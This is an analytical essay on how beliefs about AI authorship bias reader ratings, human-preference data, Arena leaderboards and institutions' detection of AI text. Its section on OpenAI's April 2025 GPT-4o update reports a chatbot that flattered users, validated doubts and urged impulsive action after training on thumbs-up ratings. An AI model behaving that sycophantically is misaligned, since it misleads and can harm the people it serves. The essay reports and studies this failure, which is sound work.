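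Other readers care about authorship for its own sake. Among people who would pay more for human writing, 81% told Abel and Johnson that they would do so because it was more meaningful, 64% mentioned writers' livelihoods and 33% had ethical or environmental concerns. None of these reasons requires believing that AI writes badly. Abel and Johnson compare them to the reasons people pay more for handmade goods that work no better than factory-made ones.

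Literary scholars disagree about how much the author should matter. Haverals and Martin cite Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author" as the best-known argument that authorship is irrelevant to interpretation. They also cite research showing that readers work out what an author meant as they read and use this to interpret the text. They describe an experiment in which people found identical metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. If part of reading a poem is trying to understand what another person meant, believing that nobody meant anything changes the experience of reading the same words.

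The argument is even stronger for personal writing. One of the texts in Nakano and colleagues' experiment was a letter of encouragement to a friend in hospital. Such a letter matters partly because someone took the time to write it, so a patient who values it less after learning that a chatbot wrote it isn't misjudging the prose. A blind rating could measure how well the letter is written, but not how much it would comfort a patient who knows where it came from.

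## How guesses about authorship enter blind ratings

Readers who see no label can still guess who wrote a text. If an AI label makes people rate a text lower, suspecting AI may do the same, so a blind rating can depend partly on whether readers think a machine wrote the text.

The size of this effect depends on how well readers can tell the two kinds of text apart. Suppose, purely for illustration, that readers silently decide who wrote each text and take a fixed penalty off every text they believe is AI-written. A share H of the AI texts (the hit rate) then loses the penalty, and so does a share F of the human texts (the false-alarm rate):

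measured AI advantage = true quality difference − penalty × (H − F)

The true quality difference here is the gap between the ratings readers would give AI texts and human texts if they never thought about who wrote them.

Suppose AI and human texts are equally good, and readers take one point off any text they think is AI-written. Readers who correctly flag 93% of AI texts and wrongly flag 4% of human texts, about the rates of the five expert readers described earlier, would rate the AI texts 0.89 points lower on average. Readers who flag 46% of AI texts and 54% of human texts, slightly worse than chance like those in the poetry experiment, would rate the AI texts 0.08 points higher. Someone who saw only the ratings might conclude that the first group had higher standards and the second slightly preferred AI prose, even though both groups would judge the writing itself the same way.

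When half the texts are AI-written and half are human-written, H − F is twice the accuracy minus one. Readers who are right 59% of the time would therefore mark AI text down by only 18% of the penalty, or 0.05 standard deviations if the full penalty is 0.28.

Readers are also rarely certain, so a more realistic version would replace H and F with the average probability readers assign to AI authorship for each kind of text. Both averages are close to zero when readers aren't thinking about AI. In Aharoni and colleagues' experiment, almost nobody suspected a machine author before the researchers revealed one, so guesses about authorship are unlikely to explain GPT-4's high ratings. By contrast, the title of the *New York Times* quiz is a question about whether AI or humans write better, so every reader thinks about authorship before the first passage.

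### Are preference quizzes really identification tests?

In a March 2026 piece about that quiz, Read argued that such preference tests often work as identification tests. When people see labels, they consistently prefer whatever is labelled human, so they evidently want to prefer human writing. Without labels, Read argues, they look for a style they associate with human authors and prefer the text that has it. If they are wrong about how AI writes, they end up choosing the AI text, and its success would then be evidence of their mistaken beliefs rather than its quality.

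Read expects tastes to follow whatever style people currently associate with human authors. Em dashes used to mark good prose and now draw suspicion on social media, and Read wonders how soon readers will prefer run-on sentences. Researchers could test this prediction by showing the same pairs of texts to new readers every year.

But hidden guesses help AI only if readers guess wrong more often than right. Let s be the share of readers who choose whichever text they think is human, a the share of those readers who guess correctly, and t the share of the remaining readers who like the AI text better. Then:

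AI's share of the vote = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)t

Suppose half of the people who took the *Times* quiz chose whichever passage they thought a human wrote. If they guessed correctly 60% of the time, AI's reported 54% of the vote would mean that 68% of the other half preferred the AI passages. If they guessed correctly only 40% of the time, that figure would be 48%. So even if Read is right that the quiz was partly an identification test, AI's passages could be more popular than the result suggests.

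Guesses about authorship can't explain the whole preference for ChatGPT's poems. In the simple model they explain very little of it, because the poems' one-point lead would require a penalty of more than 12 points on a seven-point scale. Readers also preferred easy poems before anyone could have suspected a machine of writing them. A commenter on Read's newsletter recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge undergraduates poems without the poets' names, and that the students preferred the mediocre poems and dismissed difficult ones as incoherent.

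### Whether the guess or the liking comes first

The rival account is that readers first like or dislike a text and then guess who wrote it. Dibia sees this order in critical Amazon reviews, where reviewers first make complaints such as "vague and useless" and then offer AI as the explanation. Dibia adds that the suspicion damages trust just as an AI label would, so dislike and suspicion could reinforce each other. But the reviews are weak evidence about which came first, because people may not write down their thoughts in the order they had them.

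Experiments with randomly assigned labels show that beliefs about authorship can change ratings, and some readers notice this effect in themselves. A participant in Nakano and colleagues' study thought a text was well written, but lowered the rating after hearing that AI had produced a fifth of it, because it now seemed to lack a soul.

It is harder to show that liking a text changes beliefs about its origin, but *Know Your Author* offers some indirect evidence. Readers who enjoyed a story more tended to think it had taken longer to write. Among readers who saw no author, the correlation was 0.33, perhaps because those who guessed that a person had written the story both enjoyed it more and gave longer estimates. But the correlation was 0.37 among readers who were told that Claude wrote the story and so had no need to guess. Among readers who saw the human author's name, those who read one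 of the two stories enjoyed it more than those who read the other (5.4 against 4.8 out of 7) and thought it had taken longer to write. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, but it suggests that the text itself can affect both enjoyment and beliefs about how it was written.

### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, compares two groups that probably differ in both taste and ability to recognise AI writing. The researchers later revised the paper to include more general readers.

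The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes (master's degrees in creative writing) to imitate 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

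The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited online then judged pairs of human and AI passages. No writer judged a pair that included their own work. To judge quality, readers chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also read a passage by the original author and chose the closer imitation. Readers weren't told who wrote the passages or asked to guess.

| AI passages | Readers | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI chosen | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI chosen |
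|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | MFA-trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted | General | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | MFA-trained | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make these preferences look more extreme than they were. The statistical model counted each judgment twice, once for each passage, so the published ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 means readers chose the AI passage about 2.9 times as often as the human one.

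MFA-trained readers clearly preferred human passages to those from prompted AI models, while general readers thought the AI passages were slightly better written. Both groups preferred passages from fine-tuned models to the human ones, and general readers did so by a wider margin. General readers also agreed with one another much less, so their majority preferences combine very different individual tastes.

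The researchers ran the passages through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. When MFA-trained readers judged the quality of prompted pairs, their predicted chance of choosing a passage fell from 69% at a detector score of 0.1 to 31% at a score of 0.9. For general readers, it rose from 44% to 56%.

The detector flags nearly every AI passage and no human ones, so its score mostly records who wrote each passage. The odds ratio for the effect of that score on MFA-trained readers' quality judgments is 0.13, the same as the ratio for AI against human authorship. The analysis therefore adds little to the finding that these readers preferred the human passages, and it does little to show that they recognised AI text and marked it down.

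After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only about one of the 30 AI passages, so there is very little data on how readers treat fine-tuned passages with high scores. For MFA-trained readers, the predicted chance of choosing a passage with a score of 0.9 could be anywhere from 37% to 89%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the trained readers were detecting "AI-ness", meaning features such as clichés, purple prose and too much explanation. But a creative-writing teacher would criticise these in anyone's work. The researchers estimate that clichés account for about 16% of the link between detector scores and trained readers' preferences. Even for that share, readers might have rejected the clichés either because they were stale or because they sounded like a machine.

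Readers' explanations also don't settle whether guesses about authorship affected their choices. In one published example, all three MFA-trained readers preferred a human imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte to GPT-4o's prompted version, and complained about overwrought language such as a comparison with "an overcooked spaghetti noodle". The same human passage then lost unanimously to the fine-tuned version, mainly because readers found the AI's narrative voice stronger. None of the six explanations mentions AI, which is consistent with a judgment of taste, but people can also give literary reasons for a choice they made out of suspicion. The second comparison was also slightly unfair, because the researchers had GPT-4o correct errors in the fine-tuned passages, while the human passage still contained the misspelling "fanatasizing".

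### How much recognition could explain

The label experiments suggest roughly how much of these preferences could be explained by readers recognising AI text. In the paired experiments described earlier, people chose the text labelled as AI about 43% of the time for Queneau's styles and 31% to 34% of the time for summaries and similar texts, regardless of who had written it. If MFA-trained readers recognised every AI passage and reacted as those people did to labels, they would choose AI passages that were as good as the human ones between 31% and 43% of the time.

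On quality, they chose Claude's prompted passages 43% of the time, so recognition could explain the whole shortfall. But they chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. Either they also disliked the writing in those passages, or they penalise AI much more heavily than the public does, perhaps because it competes with them for work. The heavier penalty alone wouldn't explain why Claude did so much better, unless people found its passages harder to recognise, though the detector caught nearly all of them.

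The same calculation suggests that general readers liked the fine-tuned writing itself. If all of them had mistaken the AI passage for the human one, label effects of this size would have raised its share of choices from 50% to at most 69%, but they chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. Hidden guesses about authorship could have contributed much only if most readers had guessed wrong.

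These limits are rough because they are based on label effects from other readers and other texts. The researchers could have measured recognition directly by asking other MFA-trained readers to identify the AI passage in each pair.

### The moral Turing test

Garcia and colleagues asked 230 participants to guess who had written answers to short dilemmas. Each participant judged about 45 answers, roughly half of them by AI. Some dilemmas were personal, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five people. Others were impersonal, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one, or not moral at all, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Participants also said whether they agreed with each answer's yes-or-no decision and with its reasoning, and the researchers averaged these two ratings into an agreement score.

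The table gives results for the first two groups of participants, who read unaltered answers from the two models. The numbers are differences in agreement, measured in standard deviations.

| Type of dilemma | Compared by actual author | Compared by guessed author |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral | Human answers ahead by 0.58 | "Human" answers ahead by 0.67 |
| Impersonal moral | No clear difference | "Human" answers ahead by 0.31 |
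| Personal moral | AI answers ahead by 0.49 | "Human" answers ahead by 0.50 |

When people judged answers to personal dilemmas, they agreed more with those written by AI, but also more with those they thought a human wrote. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people value AI's moral reasoning but tend to deny that AI wrote it, possibly because they favour their own group.

However, the two halves of this conclusion come mostly from different sets of answers. For the newer model, text-davinci-003, participants clearly agreed more with the AI's answers to personal dilemmas (by 0.67), but the difference by guessed author was negligible (0.11). For the older model, text-davinci-002, the difference by guessed author was large (0.84), but the difference by actual author was small enough to be chance (0.31).

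The content of an answer could also affect both the guess and the agreement. Participants tended to disagree with answers that used words such as "lives" and "save", which suggest weighing costs and benefits. In one set of answers, they also took such words as a sign of AI. People who dislike this kind of reasoning and associate it with machines would agree less with answers they call AI, even if the guess itself had no influence on them. (The association was mistaken in one respect, since the models were no more willing than people to sacrifice one person for several.)

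The procedure may have strengthened any real influence of the guess. It lists the authorship question before the agreement questions, and participants earned money for correct guesses, so they had good reason to keep authorship in mind.

In the unaltered answers, length, typing errors and first-person wording all affected whether people guessed "human". If that guess made people agree more, these features should also have affected agreement, but none had a detectable effect. This suggests that guesses had limited influence on agreement, unless other effects cancelled it out. For example, longer answers might have seemed more artificial but also better argued.

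A further 77 people read the older model's answers after GPT-3.5 had shortened them and added occasional typing errors. The edited answers were harder to detect, so under the simple model above the AI's measured advantage should have risen slightly. Instead, its lead in personal dilemmas disappeared, probably because the editing also made the answers worse by removing some of the reasoning that people had agreed with.

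The researchers did not preregister the experiment, and both models are now very old. They think the finding about guessed authorship is the most likely to hold for newer models, but say it still needs testing.

### Why comparing ratings by guess is misleading

Comparing the ratings of texts that readers called AI with those of texts they called human can suggest a bias that doesn't exist. Suppose half of the AI texts and half of the human texts are good and deserve 7 out of 10, and the rest are poor and deserve 3. Readers give every text the rating it deserves, but they call 70% of the poor texts and 30% of the good ones AI. The texts they call AI then average 4.2, and those they call human average 5.8. This 1.6-point gap looks like a penalty for AI authorship, but it arises only because readers call more of the poor texts AI.

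It is just as misleading to compare AI and human texts only among those that readers took for human. Suppose good AI texts usually pass as human and poor ones seldom do, while most human texts pass either way:

| Author | Good texts taken for human | Poor texts taken for human | Average quality of texts taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 80% | 20% | 6.2 |
| Human | 90% | 70% | 5.3 |

When readers can't tell the difference, AI text now seems about a point better than human text, although both average 5 overall. The AI texts that passed as human are a selected group, because they mostly had to be good to pass. This could partly explain why the language specialists described earlier strongly favoured machine text when they couldn't clearly identify the source. Discarding the answers of readers who guessed correctly, to keep a test "blind", creates the same problem.

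Statistical adjustment doesn't necessarily help. In an exploratory analysis of one story, *Know Your Author* divides the effect of the AI label on enjoyment into a part that works through estimated writing time and a part that doesn't. The first part lowers enjoyment by 0.99 points and the second raises it by 1.11, although readers enjoyed the story almost equally under either label.

These numbers are meaningful only if people enjoy a story more because they think it took longer to write. If they instead give a longer estimate because they enjoyed the story, someone who thinks Claude spent two hours on it probably loved it, while someone who thinks a human spent two hours on it may have found it average. Comparing these two readers would make the AI label seem to increase enjoyment.

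### Better experiments

The simplest improvement is to collect all the ratings before mentioning AI, as Aharoni and colleagues did. Guesses made afterwards can't affect the ratings, though the ratings may still affect the guesses. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that participants in that experiment favoured GPT-4's passages more on moral violations than on breaches of convention, but were better at identifying its passages about convention. Participants may have assumed that people had written the moral passages they liked, or GPT-4's style may have been less distinctive in the moral passages.

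Researchers can also have one group rate the texts and another group, recruited in the same way, guess who wrote them. The second group's guesses provide the hit and false-alarm rates without influencing the ratings. It would also help to tell only half of the raters that some texts may be AI-written. If the texts that the second group most often suspects get low ratings from all the raters, the writing itself is probably the reason. If only the raters who were told about AI rate those texts lower, suspicion is probably lowering their ratings.

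Adding a blind condition to an experiment with randomised labels can measure the influence of guesses more directly. Each human and AI text appears with a human label, an AI label and no label. As in the earlier experiments with true and false labels, the labelled conditions separate the quality difference from the penalty, as long as readers believe the labels. The blind condition shows how much readers' own guesses change the result. *Know Your Author* had all three conditions but used only AI-written stories, so it couldn't compare AI with human writing. Its blind condition also left out the author line, and a placeholder such as "Author: Anonymous" would have made the conditions easier to compare.

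The paired experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Haverals and Martin come close to this design. Suppose readers without labels chose as they would have with correct labels when they guessed right, and as they would have with reversed labels when they guessed wrong. Then:

implied accuracy of guesses = (unlabelled − reversed) / (correct − reversed)

Each term on the right is the share of people who chose the human text in that condition.

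| Task | Human text chosen, average of correct and reversed labels | Human text chosen, no labels | Implied accuracy of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 48.2% | 48.8% | 52% |
| Summaries | 42.2% | 45.0% | 58% |
| Persuasion | 47.7% | 48.9% | 54% |
| Queneau's styles | 45.4% | 44.7% | 45% |

Averaging over correct and reversed labels cancels the effect of the label, so the first column of results shows which text people preferred when authorship is set aside. The unlabelled results differ from that column by less than three percentage points, and in three of the four tasks the difference favours the human text. Mistaken guesses therefore can't explain much of the preference for AI text in these experiments. Individual readers may still have relied on guesses, since right and wrong guesses would largely cancel out in the average.

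These readers were members of the public, and their guesses about authorship seem to have been close to chance. Readers who recognise AI text reliably could give very different results. Repeating the experiment with MFA-trained readers would show how much of their dislike of prompted AI passages remains when both passages in a pair are labelled as human-written.

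## What these biases do to human-preference data

AI developers pay people to compare outputs and also collect choices from ordinary users. They use these records of which outputs people chose, called preference data, to train and rank models. Selection can distort the data through who rates, which prompts and outputs they see, which users vote, and which votes the collector keeps.

### From choices to a reward model

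A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to turn many such choices into scores is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

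A reward model is a neural network that predicts such a score for any answer, including answers nobody has rated. Developers adjust it until its scores fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The AI model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers train the AI model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. Read notes that this closely resembles a quiz that asks people to choose between human and AI passages. Developers train chatbots to win side-by-side comparisons, so it isn't surprising that they do well in them.

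Training can also turn a narrow majority into a dominant style. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. The best possible result under that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to:

original probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose a model uses two styles equally often, and raters choose the first one 53% of the time. The gap between the two styles' scores is ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. After training, the model would use the first style 77% of the time if β is 0.1, and 92% of the time if β is 0.05.

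### How the mix of raters decides the winner

The comparison of MFA-trained and general readers in the previous section shows how much the choice of raters can matter. The published odds ratios imply that trained readers preferred prompted AI passages to human ones in 26.5% of their judgments of writing quality, and general readers did so in 57.4%. If the judgments are pooled and trained readers make a share m of them, the share favoring AI passages is 0.265m + 0.574(1 − m). This equals half when m is about 24%, so most of the pooled judgments favor AI text unless trained readers make at least about a quarter of them.

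The per-model win rates in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* give almost the same threshold, 24.5%. The last three columns show the pooled result for different shares of trained readers.

| AI passages by | Trained readers | General readers | 5% trained | 14% trained | 25% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% | 60% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% | 59% | 57% | 56% |
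| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% | 49% | 46% | 43% |
| Average | 27% | 57% | 56% | 53% | 50% |

Three trained and 19 general readers judged each pair, so trained readers cast 14% of the votes. The researchers analysed the two groups separately, but a developer who pooled the votes would find that 53% favoured AI. Training a model on that result could strengthen a style that trained readers rejected almost three times out of four.

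The mix of general and trained readers also affects which AI model seems best. General readers put GPT-4o slightly ahead of Claude, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance, while trained readers put Claude far ahead. Claude takes the overall lead once trained readers cast about 9% of the votes.

Trained readers cost more, which pushes the mix of raters towards general readers. The researchers paid trained readers $7.50 per quality comparison and general readers about $15 an hour, which is 75 cents per comparison if each takes three minutes. General readers may still be the right judges for a product aimed at the public. But pooling the votes gives more weight to the larger group's taste without anyone deciding that it should.

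### Volunteer votes on Arena

The best-known public source of preference data is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Arena uses these votes to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry method. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. Many conversations involve a single model and no request for a vote, so dividing votes by conversations doesn't show how often users vote when asked.

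The way Arena collects votes affects the votes it gets. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons in March 2026. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder than usual, and more were about coding. Users tended to favour the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both tendencies.

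Arena leaves out these comparisons when the user skips the vote. Suppose 26 of 100 users prefer A, 14 prefer B, and 60 skip because they see no difference. A wins 65% of the votes cast, but would win 56% if each skip counted as half a vote for each side. If people skip only because they are busy, leaving out the skipped comparisons does not bias the win rate.

Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This helps exclude people who vote at random, but any such filter risks also excluding careful voters with unusual taste. For example, an MFA-trained reader in a pool of general readers would often disagree with the majority.

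Other corrections deal with style. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style differences to the ranking formula. For length alone, it becomes:

log-odds that A wins = r_A − r_B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here γ measures how strongly voters favour longer answers, and the scores are adjusted for that preference. Length mattered much more than formatting. With both controlled for, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

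In 2025 Arena extended the correction to emojis and tone. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers had also beaten neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

These corrections can remove real quality along with style. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate style from quality, which would take randomised experiments. The corrections also change only the ranking, so anyone who trains a reward model on the raw votes has to correct for style again. This is becoming more relevant because Arena began ranking some models in July 2026 with reward models built from millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*.

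Voters may also fail to notice errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Arena found only a weak correlation between a model's popularity with voters and its accuracy. One harmless reason is that a model that refuses to give any information makes no mistakes but is unpopular. Arena now offers a ranking that takes accuracy into account, but users have to switch it on (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*).

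Surge AI, which sells data from paid raters, argues that unpaid volunteers have no incentive to be careful. It describes a voter who preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch one. This shows that such votes happen, but not how common they are, since the company chose the example and has a competing product.

A rival ranking gives users more reason to choose carefully. *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes comparisons that appear during normal use of a chat app, which then encourages users to continue with the model they chose. A user who picks carelessly may end up with a worse assistant, although users could still choose an answer that is confident but wrong.

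### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Developers can also choose which of their models' scores to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own models to Arena.

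Part of the benefit is luck. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that this gap was within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. But a developer who can choose which score to publish will tend to publish a lucky one.

The two sides disagree about how much this matters. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty. These figures are hard to reconcile, because testing more versions should increase the gain. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

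A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. With 3,000 votes for each version, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. On Arena's scale, a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6% of comparisons, and a lead of 100 means winning 64%.

Arena also argues that the luck disappears as new votes arrive. But if the versions really differ, developers are also selecting the one that Arena's voters like most, and new votes from similar people won't change that. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a ranking should help developers find their best model. Whether the ranking does so depends on how well Arena's voters represent the people who will use the model.

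Meta's Llama 4 entry shows the risk. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then had to add the public version separately. The customised version was one of the models that fell in the ranking when Arena controlled for style, tone and emojis.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions of a model. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after its release.

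### When users' approval misled OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

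Before the release, most of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no dedicated test for it. The company released the update based on the users' approval and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

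Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from people who bother to click. If a share q of users are satisfied, a share u of those click thumbs-up, and a share v of the dissatisfied click thumbs-down, then:

measured approval = qu / [qu + (1 − q)v]

With invented but plausible numbers, this can reverse the order of two answers:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 80% | 60% |
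| Satisfied users who click thumbs-up | 1% | 2% |
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs-down | 5% | 1% |
| Measured approval | 44% | 75% |

But selection may not have been the main cause. People can enjoy flattery that is bad for them, so even a perfect sample of immediate reactions might have favoured the update.

The episode is itself a selected case. OpenAI published a detailed account because the release went wrong, while companies have little reason to write about releases where testers felt uneasy but nothing went wrong. The episode shows that experts can notice something that isn't reflected in users' approval, but not how often experts should overrule users.

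### Raters who ask a chatbot

Paid raters can save time by asking a chatbot which answer is better. Their votes then record the chatbot's preferences as if they were human ones. Suppose trained readers choose AI passages 27% of the time, but a third of them hand the task to a chatbot that chooses AI passages 70% of the time. The measured rate rises to 41%.

An often-cited 2023 paper, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when summarising medical abstracts for the study. That estimate is a poor guide to raters in late 2026, because chatbots have become much better and more popular, and because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary.

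Buyers who receive only a list of choices have little chance of noticing AI use. In the study of trained and general readers, the researchers also required two or three sentences explaining each choice. They ran these explanations through the detector Pangram and excluded anyone who had used AI to write them, as well as anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. These checks can catch people who paste in a chatbot's explanation, but not someone who copies its choice, waits, and explains it in their own words.

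Checking whether raters agree can make the problem worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, trained readers scored 0.41 when judging the quality of the prompted passages, and general readers scored 0.08. Several raters who consulted the same chatbot would probably agree much more than honest general readers do. A buyer who treats agreement as a sign of quality might reward the raters who used the chatbot and drop the honest ones.

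A more useful check would be to compare each rater's choices with those of popular chatbots, especially on pairs where people and chatbots usually disagree. A close match wouldn't prove that the rater had used AI, but it would be a reason to review their work more carefully.

### What changes when both answers come from AI

The readers in the pooled-vote example compared human text with AI text. Most preference data instead compares two AI answers, and the raters usually know this. If they take the same penalty, p, off both answers because a machine wrote them, the penalty cancels out:

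(quality of A − p) − (quality of B − p) = quality of A − quality of B

So the disclosure penalty need not distort these comparisons, and the 24% threshold doesn't apply to them directly.

But a dislike of recognisable AI style doesn't cancel out if one answer has more of it than the other. A rater who is tired of stock phrases will prefer the answer with fewer of them, while a rater who hasn't noticed them may think they sound polished. The three models' win rates above vary about twice as much with trained readers as with general readers, so trained readers' votes would probably separate the models more clearly even with no human text in the comparison.

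### Correcting the data

Developers can correct for the mix of raters only if they know the raters' backgrounds. They could record each rater's writing experience, how often the rater uses chatbots and whether the rater edits AI text. They could then weight each group as they see fit, as with the reader samples described earlier.

They could also fit a separate set of scores for each group. On the figures above, the prompted AI passages would score 0.98 points lower than the human ones among trained readers and 0.30 points higher among general readers. A developer could then choose a compromise deliberately, or offer different styles to different users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default can't suit everyone when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

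The drawback is that small groups produce imprecise scores. Trained readers' true rate of choosing GPT-4o's passages could be anywhere from 11% to 31%.

Arena publishes separate rankings for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, and for eight occupational fields. These rankings group votes by prompt, not by voter, so they may include votes from people who asked a difficult medical question but couldn't tell which answer was correct.

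Asking separate questions about accuracy and style may not help raters who can't recognise an error. In *Style Over Substance*, separate ratings significantly improved AI judges' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments. Developers can also mix in answers with known factual errors to find careless raters, much as researchers used images with known answers in the cancer-cell experiment, but this method can't check judgments of taste.

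Expert panels cost too much to judge everything, but they can check a random sample of comparisons. Developers should decide beforehand what to do if experts and users disagree. OpenAI has committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when tests with users look good. But experts are a selected group too. OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers who knew the company's behaviour guidelines well, so they might miss problems an ordinary user would notice.

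Random audits could reveal what people who don't vote think. In the thumbs-up example, developers could ask 200 randomly chosen users about each answer and estimate satisfaction to within about six or seven percentage points, enough to show that the honest answer satisfied more people. They would need to pay people or remind them to reply, or the audit would have the same selection problem as the votes. Asking again a week later would also help identify answers that people enjoyed at first but later regretted following.

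## What these biases do to oversight that relies on people noticing AI text

Many institutions restrict AI text but rely on people to notice it. A teacher reads every essay in a class and may know how each student usually writes. A peer reviewer sees one manuscript by strangers, and the journal's editor may wonder whether a chatbot wrote the review. Prize jurors read many entries quickly. Forum moderators mostly look at posts that users have flagged. Staff who check AI output before a company uses it know that a machine wrote it, so they have to notice mistakes instead.

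### What a count of reports measures

An institution usually learns only about the AI texts that someone noticed and then reported. The number of these is:

reported cases = AI texts × share read × hit rate × share reported

The hit rate here applies to the AI texts that people read, and the last term is the share of noticed texts that they report. Suppose users of a forum correctly report 160 AI posts in one month and 120 in the next. Any of the changes in the table could explain the fall.

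| What changed | AI posts | Share read | Hit rate | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | 80% | 40% | 50% | 160 |
| Less AI text | 750 | 80% | 40% | 50% | 120 |
| Twice as much AI text, but harder to notice | 2,000 | 80% | 15% | 50% | 120 |
| Less reading | 1,000 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 120 |
| Less reporting | 1,000 | 80% | 40% | 37.5% | 120 |

A moderator who knew only the number of reports couldn't tell whether AI posts had fallen by a quarter or doubled.

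The share reported can change for reasons unrelated to AI text. A teacher who suspects an essay is AI-written but can't prove it may not report it. A few people may also do most of the reporting. On Wikipedia, three editors placed about 70% of the AI flags, so the count would have fallen by about that much if they had lost interest.

The total also includes mistaken reports. The same formula gives their number, using human texts and the false-alarm rate. If the forum has 9,000 human posts and readers wrongly suspect 5% of those they read, they make 180 false reports in the first month, more than the 160 correct ones. A news story about AI could make readers more suspicious and raise the total, even if no new AI text appeared.

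### Two cases in which researchers knew the answer

Researchers can measure how much AI text goes unreported if they submit it themselves. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised online psychology exams at the University of Reading, in England. They used the names of invented students and didn't tell the markers. The markers raised no concerns about 94% of the submissions. On average, the AI answers earned higher grades than real students' work.

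The markers read every answer, so the 6% of AI answers they flagged is the share they suspected multiplied by the share of those suspicions they reported. If they reported only half of their suspicions, they suspected 12% of the AI answers. The test can't separate the two rates, but either way the university learned of only 6%. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because both the model and the markers' experience of AI text have changed.

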